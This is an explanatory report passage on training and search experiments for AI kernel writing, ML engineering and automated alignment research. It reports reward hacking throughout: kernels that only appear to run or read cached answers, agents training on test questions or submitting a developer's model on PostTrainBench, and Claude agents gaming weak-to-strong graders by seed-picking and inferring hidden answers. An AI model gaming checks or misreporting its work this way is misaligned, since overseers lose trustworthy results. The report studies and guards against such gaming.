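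Baronio and colleagues trained QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 180 KernelBench tasks and tested it on 100 others, with 16 attempts of eight turns each. They measured speedups relative to eager mode and counted failures as zero.

| | QwQ-32B | RL with one turn | Kevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in at least one attempt | 56% | 82% | 82% |
| Average success of one attempt | 11% | 45% | 46% |
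| Mean speedup, best attempt | 0.53× | 0.85× | 1.10× |
| Mean speedup, average attempt | 0.08× | 0.35× | 0.40× |

RL improved the model a great deal, and training over several turns mainly made the kernels faster. But the 1.10 speedup comes from picking the fastest of up to 128 kernels per task. The average attempt was still far slower than ordinary PyTorch.

Other groups have since surpassed this result. *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu et al., 2026) trained ByteDance's 230-billion-parameter Seed1.6 on 6,000 synthetic tasks, allowing up to 150 turns per attempt in training and 200 in testing. The share of KernelBench tasks on which the model beat torch.compile rose from 27.2 to 96.8 percent. Its typical speedup over torch.compile, counting only the best correct kernel from each attempt, rose from 0.69× to 2.11×.

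Dai and colleagues used a coarser reward than Kevin's. A wrong kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the correct kernel is over 5 percent faster than eager mode, and to 3 if it also beats torch.compile by that margin. Raw speedups are a noisy measure of skill because they vary a lot with how easy a task is. When Dai and colleagues used the raw speedup as the reward, the trained model beat torch.compile on only 60.4 percent of tasks. *LEAP* (2026) ranks attempts at the same task against each other instead of choosing reward values by hand.

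Even with a good reward, the first training run collapsed after 17 steps, so Dai and colleagues had to prepare the model by running simpler RL and training it to imitate its own successful attempts.

When the startup Makora trained GPT-5 with RL to write GPU kernels, correctness improved much more than speed. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, report that the share of kernels correct on the first attempt rose from 43.7 to 77.0 percent. The typical speedup relative to PyTorch's compiler rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, so the kernels were still slower than the compiler's. Tehrani and colleagues attribute this to a reward that put little weight on speed and to the trained model solving more of the hard tasks, where speedups are smaller.

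### Correct kernels that save no time

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, studied why models learn to write correct kernels that bring little speedup. They built an environment called KernelGYM for kernels written in Triton, a Python-based language that is easier to write than CUDA. KernelGYM runs only one task at a time on each GPU, because a second program would distort the timing. Each kernel runs in a fresh process, since faulty kernels often crash. KernelGYM also records which of the model's kernels ran and marks an attempt as incorrect if none did. Without this check, the model stopped improving after about 50 training steps.

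With the check on, more and more kernels matched or slightly beat the reference, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped growing after about 100 steps. The models had learned to write kernels for only a trivial part of the computation, such as a simple sum, and leave the slow parts to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. In one case, the model's kernel accounted for 0.014 percent of the GPU time, so speeding it up could save almost nothing. In a better solution to the same task, the model's kernels accounted for 86 percent.

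Their remedy was to add this share to the reward for correct kernels:

reward = 1 + speedup + share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels

Suppose a lazy kernel has a speedup of 1.0 and a share near zero, while a fused one has a speedup of 1.3 and a share of 0.86. Adding the share to the reward leaves the lazy kernel at about 2.0 but raises the fused one from 2.3 to 3.16, which makes the difference much clearer. Slowing a kernel down to increase its share of the total time doesn't raise the reward, because the speedup term falls by more than the share rises, at least while the speedup is below the cap of 3 that Liu and colleagues set. They also dropped every attempt with a share below 30 percent from the training data, and some of those between 30 and 40 percent.

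After a round of imitation training, 5.6 percent of an 8-billion-parameter model's kernels on Level 2 were at least 1.2 times as fast as eager mode. RL raised this to 20.0 percent. A 14-billion-parameter version reached 25.6 percent, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (26.7) and GPT-5 (28.6). It reached 47.8 percent when it got more turns and kept its best kernel. But only 1.9 percent of the larger model's kernels were at least 1.2 times as fast as torch.compile, compared with 3.6 percent of GPT-5's. An ordinary compiler could therefore already provide most of the gain over eager mode. Dai and colleagues did far better against torch.compile, but they used a model about 16 times as large, allowed many more turns, and counted only the best kernel from each attempt.

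### Separate rewards for the plan and the code

A kernel can be slow because of a bad plan or wrong because of a bug in the code, and a single score doesn't distinguish these cases. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the reward. The model first writes a plan and then the code. The plan tokens get a reward for speedup and the code tokens get a reward for correctness, so code that correctly implements a slow plan still gets full credit.

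The split helps less when the plan is good but the code is wrong. Speedup counts as zero for incorrect code, so one indexing error is enough to give a very good plan a score of zero. Woo and colleagues reduce this problem by giving updates to the plan a tenth of the usual weight, so that the model doesn't abandon a promising strategy before learning to implement it.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the split solved 78 percent of Level 1 tasks within ten tries, compared with 65 to 75 percent when trained with various mixtures of the two rewards applied to the whole answer. Each result comes from a single training run, tested on 100 tasks, so the split's lead over the best mixture could be due to chance.

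The effect of Woo and colleagues' verification is much clearer. An attempt gets a reward only if a rule-based program and a second AI model both accept it as a real kernel that does the main computation. Woo and colleagues also used it to retest other models, including AutoTriton, an earlier model trained with RL to write kernels. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within ten tries.

| | Level 1, output tests only | Level 1, verified | Level 2, output tests only | Level 2, verified |
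|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 25 | 23 | 56 | 0 |
| AutoTriton | 87 | 57 | 94 | 1 |
| TritonRL, first version | 81 | 78 | 77 | 23 |
| TritonRL, best version | 88 | 88 | 37 | 28 |

AutoTriton passed nearly all the output tests on Level 2, but almost none of its solutions were genuine. The first version of TritonRL also took many shortcuts on Level 2, even though Woo and colleagues had trained it with the verification in place. Its RL tasks were all single operations, so learning to do those properly evidently didn't stop it from cheating on fused ones.

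### What the repairs cost

The most common shortcuts only appear to use a custom kernel. For instance, the model calls the existing library and adds a kernel that never runs or changes nothing. Other shortcuts exploit the measurement. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a safeguard against kernels that read the correct answer from memory the reference program has just used.

Reward hacking is worst when the model is too weak for the task. Baronio and colleagues saw it often in a 7-billion-parameter model, which rarely wrote a correct kernel. If a group of answers contains many failures and one successful cheat, the cheat gets a large positive advantage and the model quickly learns to repeat it. Switching to QwQ-32B helped, but the stronger model still used PyTorch for the difficult operations, so the researchers gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional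 operators.

Such rules can also punish good engineering. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a model that left a compute-heavy convolution to the library and fused only the lighter operations around it. The lab regards this as a sign of better judgment, since models that tried to rewrite everything often failed. Baronio and colleagues would have given the same kind of answer a zero. Both positions are reasonable, because the library version may be very hard to beat, but a model that never attempts the hard part won't learn it. Comparing outputs and timings doesn't show which behavior to reward, so the designers have to decide what skill they want.

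Using a second model as a judge is more flexible but introduces errors. Woo and colleagues measured false positive and false negative rates of 2 percent each against a stronger model's verdicts, and single-digit percentage rates against human experts, who checked only 22 kernels. Even a 2 percent false positive rate can matter when genuine solutions are rare. If 1,000 attempts pass the output tests but only 20 are genuine, a judge that wrongly accepts 2 percent of the cheats lets about 20 through, so about half of the rewarded attempts are cheats.

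Dai and colleagues set aside 128 GPUs just for checking and timing kernels. Tehrani and colleagues saved 227.6 hours of grading in three weeks by reusing old results when the model submitted the same code again, which happened about 16 percent of the time. To guard against timing errors, *MusaCoder* (2026) treats implausibly large speedups as failures, and the Stanford lab trims outlying rewards.

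The repairs were still going on in late 2026. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that another round of automated repairs made KernelBench graders considerably harder to exploit. Kernel researchers can settle doubts about a speedup by timing the kernel in a real model, which lets them find and fix faulty graders. This is a big advantage over alignment researchers, who, Griffin argues, can't safely run the equivalent test on very capable systems.

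### Newer training results

Training experiments from the second half of 2026 extend the method to chips with less public code to learn from. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to write kernels for AMD's GPUs. How much RL added depended heavily on the task:

| Correct solutions | Before training | After imitation | After imitation and RL |
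|---|---|---|---|
| Translating PyTorch into AMD's HIP language, one try | 14.5% | 31.5% | 34.0% |
| Writing Triton kernels, three rounds of revision | 4.9% | 10.3% | 33.2% |

On both tasks, the small model scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on correctness, though those models were already old by then. Its kernels were not always faster, and none of the models solved the hardest group of Triton tasks. Unlike Baronio and colleagues, the AMD team found it useful to give partial credit for code that compiled, because full successes were too rare for the model to learn from them alone.

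*Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) reports correct kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips on 73 of 100 Level 1 tasks, 35 of 100 Level 2 tasks and 10 of 50 Level 3 tasks. None of the Level 3 kernels was faster than eager mode.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports an RL experiment in which a model proposed 320 edits to existing kernels, none of which made a kernel faster. In 208 cases the edit couldn't be applied because the model failed to reproduce the lines it was editing. The strict grader rejected all 37 edits that ran but broke the computation. Another 52 edits passed every test, but without any speedups the model had no real successes to learn from.

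### From isolated kernels to working systems

A large speedup on one kernel may hardly speed up the whole system. *Kernel Forge* (2026), which uses search rather than training, made some operations in real models up to 2.83 times as fast. The largest gains often came on operations that take up little of the total running time. If an operation takes 5 percent of that time, making it 2.83 times as fast saves only about 3 percent overall. Chipmakers often already provide excellent kernels for the operations that take the most time.

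Speedups may also depend on the test conditions. Baronio and colleagues caution that theirs hold only for the input sizes in the tasks and the type of GPU they used. AMD's platform can retest kernels on input sizes that the agent hasn't seen, which catches some speedups that are specific to the original sizes. *LLM4LLM* (2026) inserts each candidate into a real model's code, then checks the model's output and total response time.

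In the training experiments, the models started with a chosen operation and a reference that defined the right answer. An engineer also has to work out which operation is slowing a system down, whether small numerical differences matter, and how the new code will interact with everything else. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested more of this work with 31 tasks taken from code changes that developers had merged into PyTorch and two popular programs for running language models. The AI models tested, which included GPT-5.4, completed 18.71 percent of the tasks on average. Their kernels preserved the larger system's accuracy in 47.65 percent of cases and on average did not make the system faster. The models were general-purpose ones without special kernel training, and current ones would probably do better, but these results are far below the near-perfect KernelBench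 scores.

Developers could also train on such realistic tasks. Testing the whole system would make many shortcuts pointless, because a kernel that only appears fast doesn't speed up the system. But each reward would take longer to compute, and the tasks are much harder to collect. Huang and colleagues examined about 2,000 code changes by hand to get their 31 tasks, while Dai and colleagues could generate thousands of isolated tasks automatically.

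## Training and search experiments on model-training tasks and benchmark scores

Much of capabilities research consists of changing how a model learns and testing whether the resulting model is better. The change might be a new learning rate, cleaner data or a different update rule, and the test might measure the model's prediction error or its accuracy on a benchmark. Some of this work was automated long before language models could write code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes earlier programs that tuned settings or designed neural networks, sometimes using RL, and checked the results automatically. Those programs chose from a limited set of options, while language-model agents can change almost anything in the code, but their changes still can't be graded until a model has been trained.

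### Slower, noisier and more expensive rewards

Training even a small language model takes minutes or hours, while a grader can time a kernel hundreds of times in a few seconds. One INTELLECT-3 update used 4,096 rollouts and took 25 minutes. If each rollout had needed a GPU for five hours, the update would have taken almost two days.

The same recipe also scores slightly differently each time it is run, because training involves random choices such as the order of the data. Suppose recipe A is truly half a point better than recipe B, and each recipe's scores have a standard deviation of one point. If the grader runs each recipe once, B will score higher about 36 percent of the time. Reducing that to 5 percent would require averaging about 22 runs of each recipe.

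RL can tolerate some noise because errors in both directions tend to cancel out over many rollouts. Search is more vulnerable because it keeps the highest score. If 500 equally good recipes were each run once with the same spread in scores, the highest score would be about three points above average by luck alone. Outsiders often can't check for this. Of the 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

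### RL on machine learning competitions

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The tasks include classifying leaves and predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. The model writes a plan and a program, the environment runs the program, and the reward is the quality of its predictions on data whose labels the program can't see.

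Standard RL favored programs that ran quickly. Many programs run in parallel, and the training software updates the model as results come in, so fast programs produce more updates than slow ones. Suppose one worker runs only 10-second programs with an advantage of 0.2 each, while another runs only 100-second programs with an advantage of 1. This is what happens in 1,000 seconds:

| | Fast programs | Slow programs |
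|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 100 | 10 |
| Total push on the weights | 100 × 0.2 = 20 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Total push, weighted by duration | 100 × 0.2 × 10 = 200 | 10 × 1 × 100 = 1,000 |

Yang and colleagues multiply each update by the time the program took, divided by the average time in the batch. Without this weighting, the model learns to prefer faster programs even when they score worse. In one text task, it settled on a simple method that ran in under a second, although a slower method scored higher. The weighting improved the best solutions by an average of 3.85 percent.

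Sparse reward was a bigger problem. A program that does everything right but saves its predictions in the wrong place fails, just like one that crashes while loading the data. To tell them apart, a second copy of the model inserts print statements into each program, such as "loaded data" after the line that loads the data. Failed programs start at −10 and gain 0.1 for each of up to seven messages that appear. Valid solutions generally score between −1 and 1, so a program can't get a good reward just by printing messages. The second copy isn't trained, because a model rewarded for the messages could learn to insert them in the wrong places. Partial credit improved the best solutions by about 22 percent.

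After training, Yang and colleagues took the best of 128 solutions for each task and compared it with what larger models had achieved by search. The trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight tasks and lost on three. On the twelfth, Claude produced no valid submission. Four of the tasks show how much the results varied:

| | Qwen2.5-3B with search | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | Qwen2.5-3B after RL |
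|---|---|---|---|
| Finding emotional phrases in tweets (higher is better) | 0.027 | 0.448 | 0.596 |
| Grading essays (higher is better) | 0.331 | 0.794 | 0.746 |
| Matching phrases in patents (higher is better) | 0.065 | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Classifying leaves (lower is better) | 0.884 | 0.436 | 0.124 |

So RL can work on tasks whose rewards come from training a model, even with a very small agent. But Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which Qwen could already produce a valid submission, and the larger models date from 2024. They also spent one to three days on eight GPUs training a separate copy of Qwen for each task, so the results don't show that practice on one competition helps with the next. The same grader provided the training rewards and the final scores, so the model may have partly adapted to those test sets.

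A good score didn't always require machine learning either. In the tweet task, the model once wrote a program that picked out phrases by applying the competition's scoring formula to the test tweets, without training anything.

### Search and RL on research ideas

Kaggle tasks mostly reward competent use of known methods. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted models to come up with new methods. In their system, one language model proposes ideas in plain English, another turns each idea into code, and a cluster of GPUs runs the experiments.

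Si and colleagues built two environments. In the first, the model has to improve GRPO, the RL update rule, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model gets better at mathematics in a fixed time. The second is based on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a given prediction error as fast as possible. They fixed the training time at 25 minutes in this environment so that every experiment would take equally long, and used 1 divided by the final prediction error as the reward.

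Their search generated 50 ideas per round for the first environment and 80 for the second. Some were variations on earlier ideas that had beaten the starting code, and others had to be new. After ten rounds, the best results were:

| | Accuracy in mathematics | Time to reach the speedrun's target |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best idea from search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
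| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The gains over the starting code are large. In mathematics, the search beat the best human result, from a student in a Stanford course, by 0.6 points, but this lead is much less meaningful because the search's score is the highest among 500 ideas. On the speedrun, where people had been improving the record for a long time, the best human recipe was more than nine times as fast as the one the search found. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mostly stopped improving early.

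Si and colleagues also trained the model that proposes ideas, Qwen3-30B, with GRPO, using the experiment results as rewards. In the mathematics environment, the average accuracy from its ideas rose from 25.3 to 34.3 percent over 40 rounds. The average stayed below the unchanged code's 48 percent because ideas that failed to run counted as zero. In the speedrun environment, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. The best idea in each round did not clearly improve in either environment.

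The average reward can rise without better ideas if fewer ideas fail. The unchanged speedrun code receives a reward of about 0.307. If every idea that ran had received exactly that reward, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63 to 80 percent would explain the whole gain.

An example shows why RL pushes a model this way. Suppose the model can propose either a safe idea that always gives 50 percent accuracy or bold ideas that give 70 percent one time in ten and otherwise fail.

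| | Average score | Best of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe idea | 50 | 50 |
| Bold ideas | 7 | 70, with a probability of 99.5% |

GRPO makes the safe idea more likely because that idea usually scores above the group average. A search would keep the bold idea that worked and discard the failures. For research, the second column usually matters more, because a developer only needs to find a better training method once.

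Qwen3-30B became more cautious. At the start, 51 of 128 speedrun ideas were versions of two simple changes, either replacing one normalization layer with another or averaging saved copies of the model's weights. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The model also reasoned for less time before answering. Si and colleagues suggest it did so because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were more likely to fail. They tried showing the model its earlier results, rewarding longer reasoning and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped those experiments after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds.

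The experiment shows that a rising reward curve is weak evidence that a model is getting better at discovery. It doesn't prove that search is better than RL for research. Si and colleagues ran the search with much stronger models than the one they trained, and the training used only one prompt per environment, so the model had no variety of problems to learn from. Other RL objectives, such as the one Yuksekgonul and colleagues used to favor the best attempt, might avoid the collapse.

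The speedrun training was also expensive. Each round used 1,024 GPUs at once and took up to 427 GPU-hours to produce 128 rewards. All 68 rounds would have taken up to 29,000 GPU-hours, or about $58,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, for a single research problem.

The rewards also depended on which model wrote the code. In the mathematics environment, 84 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it implemented them itself, but only 42 percent ran when GPT-5 implemented them. A good idea could therefore receive a reward of zero because another model failed to implement it.

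### Agents that post-train small models

In these two experiments, people chose the problem and supplied the data, and Si and colleagues also provided working code. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the work to the agent. It covers post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only predicts text into a useful assistant. An agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target benchmark, internet access and 10 hours on one GPU. It must find or create the training data, choose a method, write the code and submit a trained model. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Four base models and seven benchmarks give 28 combinations.

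The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to benchmarks on which official post-training raised scores less. For example, a point on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent | 9.9 |
| Base models shown a few examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
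| Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent | 23.2 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach a score of about 30 fairly easily, since base models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and a little training fixes that. Even a few examples in the prompt recover much of the lost score. Getting close to 50 probably requires harder methods, such as RL or learning from a stronger model.

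Scores have risen since then. A later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9 for the best agent. On version 1.1, which the team released in July 2026 to make cheating harder, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 33.8.

Agents sometimes train a model to score higher on a single benchmark than the developer's own version does. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on BFCL, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent only had to raise the model's score on one test.

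The results varied a lot between runs. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the average on BFCL was 52.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. Each combination costs up to $30 in GPU time, so 100,000 such rewards would cost up to $3 million, not counting the cost of running the agent.

### Cheating on PostTrainBench

An AI judge inspected the agents' code and data. Runs that it caught cheating got the base model's score. In one set of tests, it flagged 23 violations by five agents. The most common violation was training on the test questions. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times to make the model memorize them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its supposedly synthetic training data, and in one case renamed the functions but kept the logic and the tests. Kimi K2.5, after several failed attempts at training, submitted the developer's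 post-trained model.

Some violations may have been mistakes. The BFCL test questions are stored online under the label "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used them without identifying them as test questions. In another run, the same agent noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in its working memory by then.

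The best-scoring agent, Claude Opus 4.6, also had the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. The evidence for that is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations.

It can also be unclear what counts as cheating. Opus 4.6 looked at which test questions its model got wrong and created training data for those weaknesses. Human developers do much the same with practice questions, but Opus 4.6 used the final test. A developer who trained agents on PostTrainBench would have to settle many such cases in advance, because RL would reinforce any cheating that the judge missed.

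### Turning published benchmarks into environments

PostTrainBench has only 28 combinations, too few to train an agent that will generalize. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to produce similar tasks. Software collects papers from major conferences and tasks from an existing evaluation platform, then AI agents find the datasets and get the scoring code to run. This process turned 547 candidates into 315 working environments.

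Gao and colleagues dropped tasks that needed special hardware, including those on kernels, and tasks on which an AI judge gave inconsistent scores. They also kept only tasks on which GPT-5-mini beat a small base model by at least 10 percentage points, so that post-training had room to improve the score. This left 281 environments, about one in seven of them safety benchmarks.

They then had stronger models attempt the tasks, with up to five hours per attempt, and kept 324 good sessions. They trained two open models to imitate these sessions, without RL. A model with 35 billion parameters improved from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench, slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, which scored 27.8 in the same setup. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.4.

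After this training, the 35-billion-parameter model completed a valid training run in all 28 combinations, up from 15. It also learned some basic engineering practices, such as making sure that a trained model stops when it has finished its answer. But it learned little about the hardest problems. The stronger models rarely achieved a measurable improvement in difficult mathematics, so few of those sessions were left to imitate.

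Gao and colleagues also tested how best to choose the sessions, using a shorter version of PostTrainBench with 12 combinations:

| Sessions kept for training | Score |
|---|---|
| Those that improved the target score | 26.1 |
| Those without known bad habits | 30.7 |
| Those that met both conditions | 53.3 |

The bad habits included trying one recipe after another without looking at what the model was getting wrong. An agent can do this and still get a better score, so the score alone was a poor guide to which sessions were worth learning from. RL has the same weakness when it rewards only the final result. The test was small, though, and a longer RL run might remove habits that usually lead to worse results.

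### Research problems from recent papers

In PostTrainBench, an agent can do well with methods already widely known. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested whether agents can invent better ones. They took five papers that major conferences had highlighted in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scoring program and the baseline methods. The topics included tokenizing materials-science text and explaining time-series predictions. An agent has up to 24 hours on one GPU to beat the baselines.

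An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the original paper's method. The five problems consist of 39 smaller tasks, and on average the agent produced valid results for only 26.5 percent of them. Common failures included impatience, poor use of time and overconfidence in weak ideas.

The agents look better on the project's leaderboard, where Garikaparthi and colleagues list the GPT-5 agent at 76.3 percent of the published methods' results, based on its best run for each problem. GPT-5.2-Codex has 62.1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 24.0 percent because it made no valid submission on three problems. These percentages are hard to interpret, because if a new method scores 90 and the older one scores 87, an agent that merely reruns the older method gets 97 percent. All three models are also well behind the current ones, so the leaderboard is a poor guide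 to what AI can do now.

ResearchGym also shows how few published research problems make convenient environments. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers. Automatic filters for objective scoring, public code and modest computing needs left 90, and manual checks left five. They prioritized variety and quality over quantity, so more than five could be suitable. But they say reliable grading is the main obstacle to adding more problems, even though these papers came with their own scoring code.

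### From small experiments to large models

Developers mostly care about models far larger than any in these experiments, and they can't use full-size training runs as rewards. A run on 20,000 GPUs for 60 days would take 28.8 million GPU-hours, or about $58 million at $2 per GPU-hour, to produce one score. The same amount of computing could run more than 8 million of the 25-minute speedrun experiments. An RL environment for training recipes therefore has to use small models as a proxy for large ones.

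The proxy can mislead even when every measurement is correct. In this invented example, two changes to a training recipe reduce a model's prediction error by different amounts at different sizes:

| Model size | Reduction from change A | Reduction from change B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion parameters | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 10 billion parameters | 0.00 | 0.02 |

An agent rewarded on the smallest model would learn to propose changes like A, although only B helps the largest one. Testing at two sizes would reveal the trend, but training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as much computing. For the speedrun, that would raise the cost of one reward from about $7 to almost $700.

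The experiments provide little direct evidence on how often small gains carry over. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their best ideas might not work at a larger scale or on other data, and they didn't test this. They did find that a recipe chosen for its low prediction error after 25 minutes also reached the speedrun's target much faster, but the model was the same size in both cases. The models that agents train in PostTrainBench have at most 4 billion parameters.

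*Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* offers some evidence on whether gains on one benchmark carry over to similar work. It compares models on a new set of tasks based on Django, a popular web framework. Some of the models had additional training on solutions to SWE-bench, a well-known test of fixing software bugs. Rankings on standard coding benchmarks often didn't match rankings on the new tasks. So a research agent that learns to raise a particular benchmark score may not be learning to make models better in general.

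A research skill could still carry over when a particular recipe doesn't. An agent that has learned to inspect failures, change one thing at a time and repeat surprising results could use those habits on a model of any size. Developers could test whether an agent has learned such habits, or only which settings work well on small models, by training it on experiments with small models and then giving it a few problems with much larger ones. Gao and colleagues haven't yet tried having their trained agent improve its own successor.

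These problems weaken the claim that capabilities research is easy to train on. Many of its tasks have an automatic score, but the score may be expensive to obtain, noisy or measured on the wrong model, and optimizing the average score can discourage the unusual ideas that research depends on. Experiments on small models can be just as misleading in alignment research. Capabilities developers do eventually find out how good the large model is, but if it contains dozens of changes, they learn little from that result about which ones helped.

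## Experiments with AI agents improving automatically scored alignment measures

Alignment researchers have built environments similar to PostTrainBench, in which an agent changes how a model learns and a program scores the resulting model. In two 2026 studies, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program had teams of Claude agents try to improve alignment scores of this kind. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers.

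In both studies, the agents' weights stayed fixed while they searched for better scores. They could read notes on what had worked before, but they weren't trained on the scores they earned. The results show that some alignment tasks can be scored automatically and that existing models can raise those scores. Neither study tested whether RL on such tasks would make a model a better alignment researcher.

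### Learning from a weak teacher

The April 2026 study by Wen and colleagues was the one on weak-to-strong supervision, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Its score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR, and the research group EleutherAI writes it as

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the teacher's performance, "student" is the strong model's performance after training on the teacher's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels instead. With accuracies of 60 percent for weak, 75 percent for student and 80 percent for ceiling, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.75.

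Computing a PGR requires the correct labels. Wen and colleagues have them because their experiment only simulates the real problem. People supervising a system smarter than themselves would have neither the correct labels nor a ceiling, so they could not compute a PGR.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The three tasks were predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, judging whether an answer to a math problem is correct, and doing the same for a program. The agents worked on the chat task, and the researchers kept the other two for later tests. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which had separate workspaces but shared a forum and could exchange code. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR.

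Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. That took 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

This is an impressive result, but the comparison was uneven. The two people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked several times as many hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the test data in effect became practice data, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 0.97 may come from selecting methods that happened to suit that test.

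Many of the agents' ideas were simple. In one, the student trained first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. Another kept the labels that fit how the strong model internally groups similar examples, and reached 0.75. Several of these directions worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail.

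Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining the model's internals or giving some examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In development runs, a fixed workflow also led to worse results. Agents without one tended to start with a small experiment and do a full training run only if it worked.

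### How well the methods transferred

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, gives the results on the other two tasks. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still double the best human-tuned result. Another leading method got 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

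Wen and colleagues report that the production trial, whose half-point gain was within the noise, tested a method with a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic's summary instead describes it as a test of the agents' most effective method, which had a PGR of 0.97. The tested method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong by comparing them with the strong model's own untrained preferences. In production, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the preferences was too crude, because it made the model choose A or B without any reasoning. The trial shows that one good method failed on a first attempt, and nobody has reported how the 0.97 method would do in production.

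### Shortcuts around the teacher

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the math data, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so an agent could ignore the teacher and pick that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best, and some worked out a few of the hidden answers from changes in their score.

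Wen and colleagues did not predict any of this. When they fixed one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours of work, which is too few for useful research. Testing on less familiar data didn't always expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns often held there. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

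Running a program is normally an excellent way to check it. It counts as cheating here only because the experiment stands in for a future in which people can't check the work. A kernel environment can accept any honest way of making the kernel faster, but the designers of a weak-to-strong environment have to anticipate and rule out sensible methods that won't be available in that future.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

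Many other alignment problems already have public benchmarks, so researchers don't need to invent a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten such problems and had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on each one separately. The agents had to find a training method that made a small open model score better on three to five benchmarks at once.

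The work went in a loop:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Each of five other agents chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or borrowed answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
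5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five agents could see it. The agents then tried something else, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that the method achieves:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

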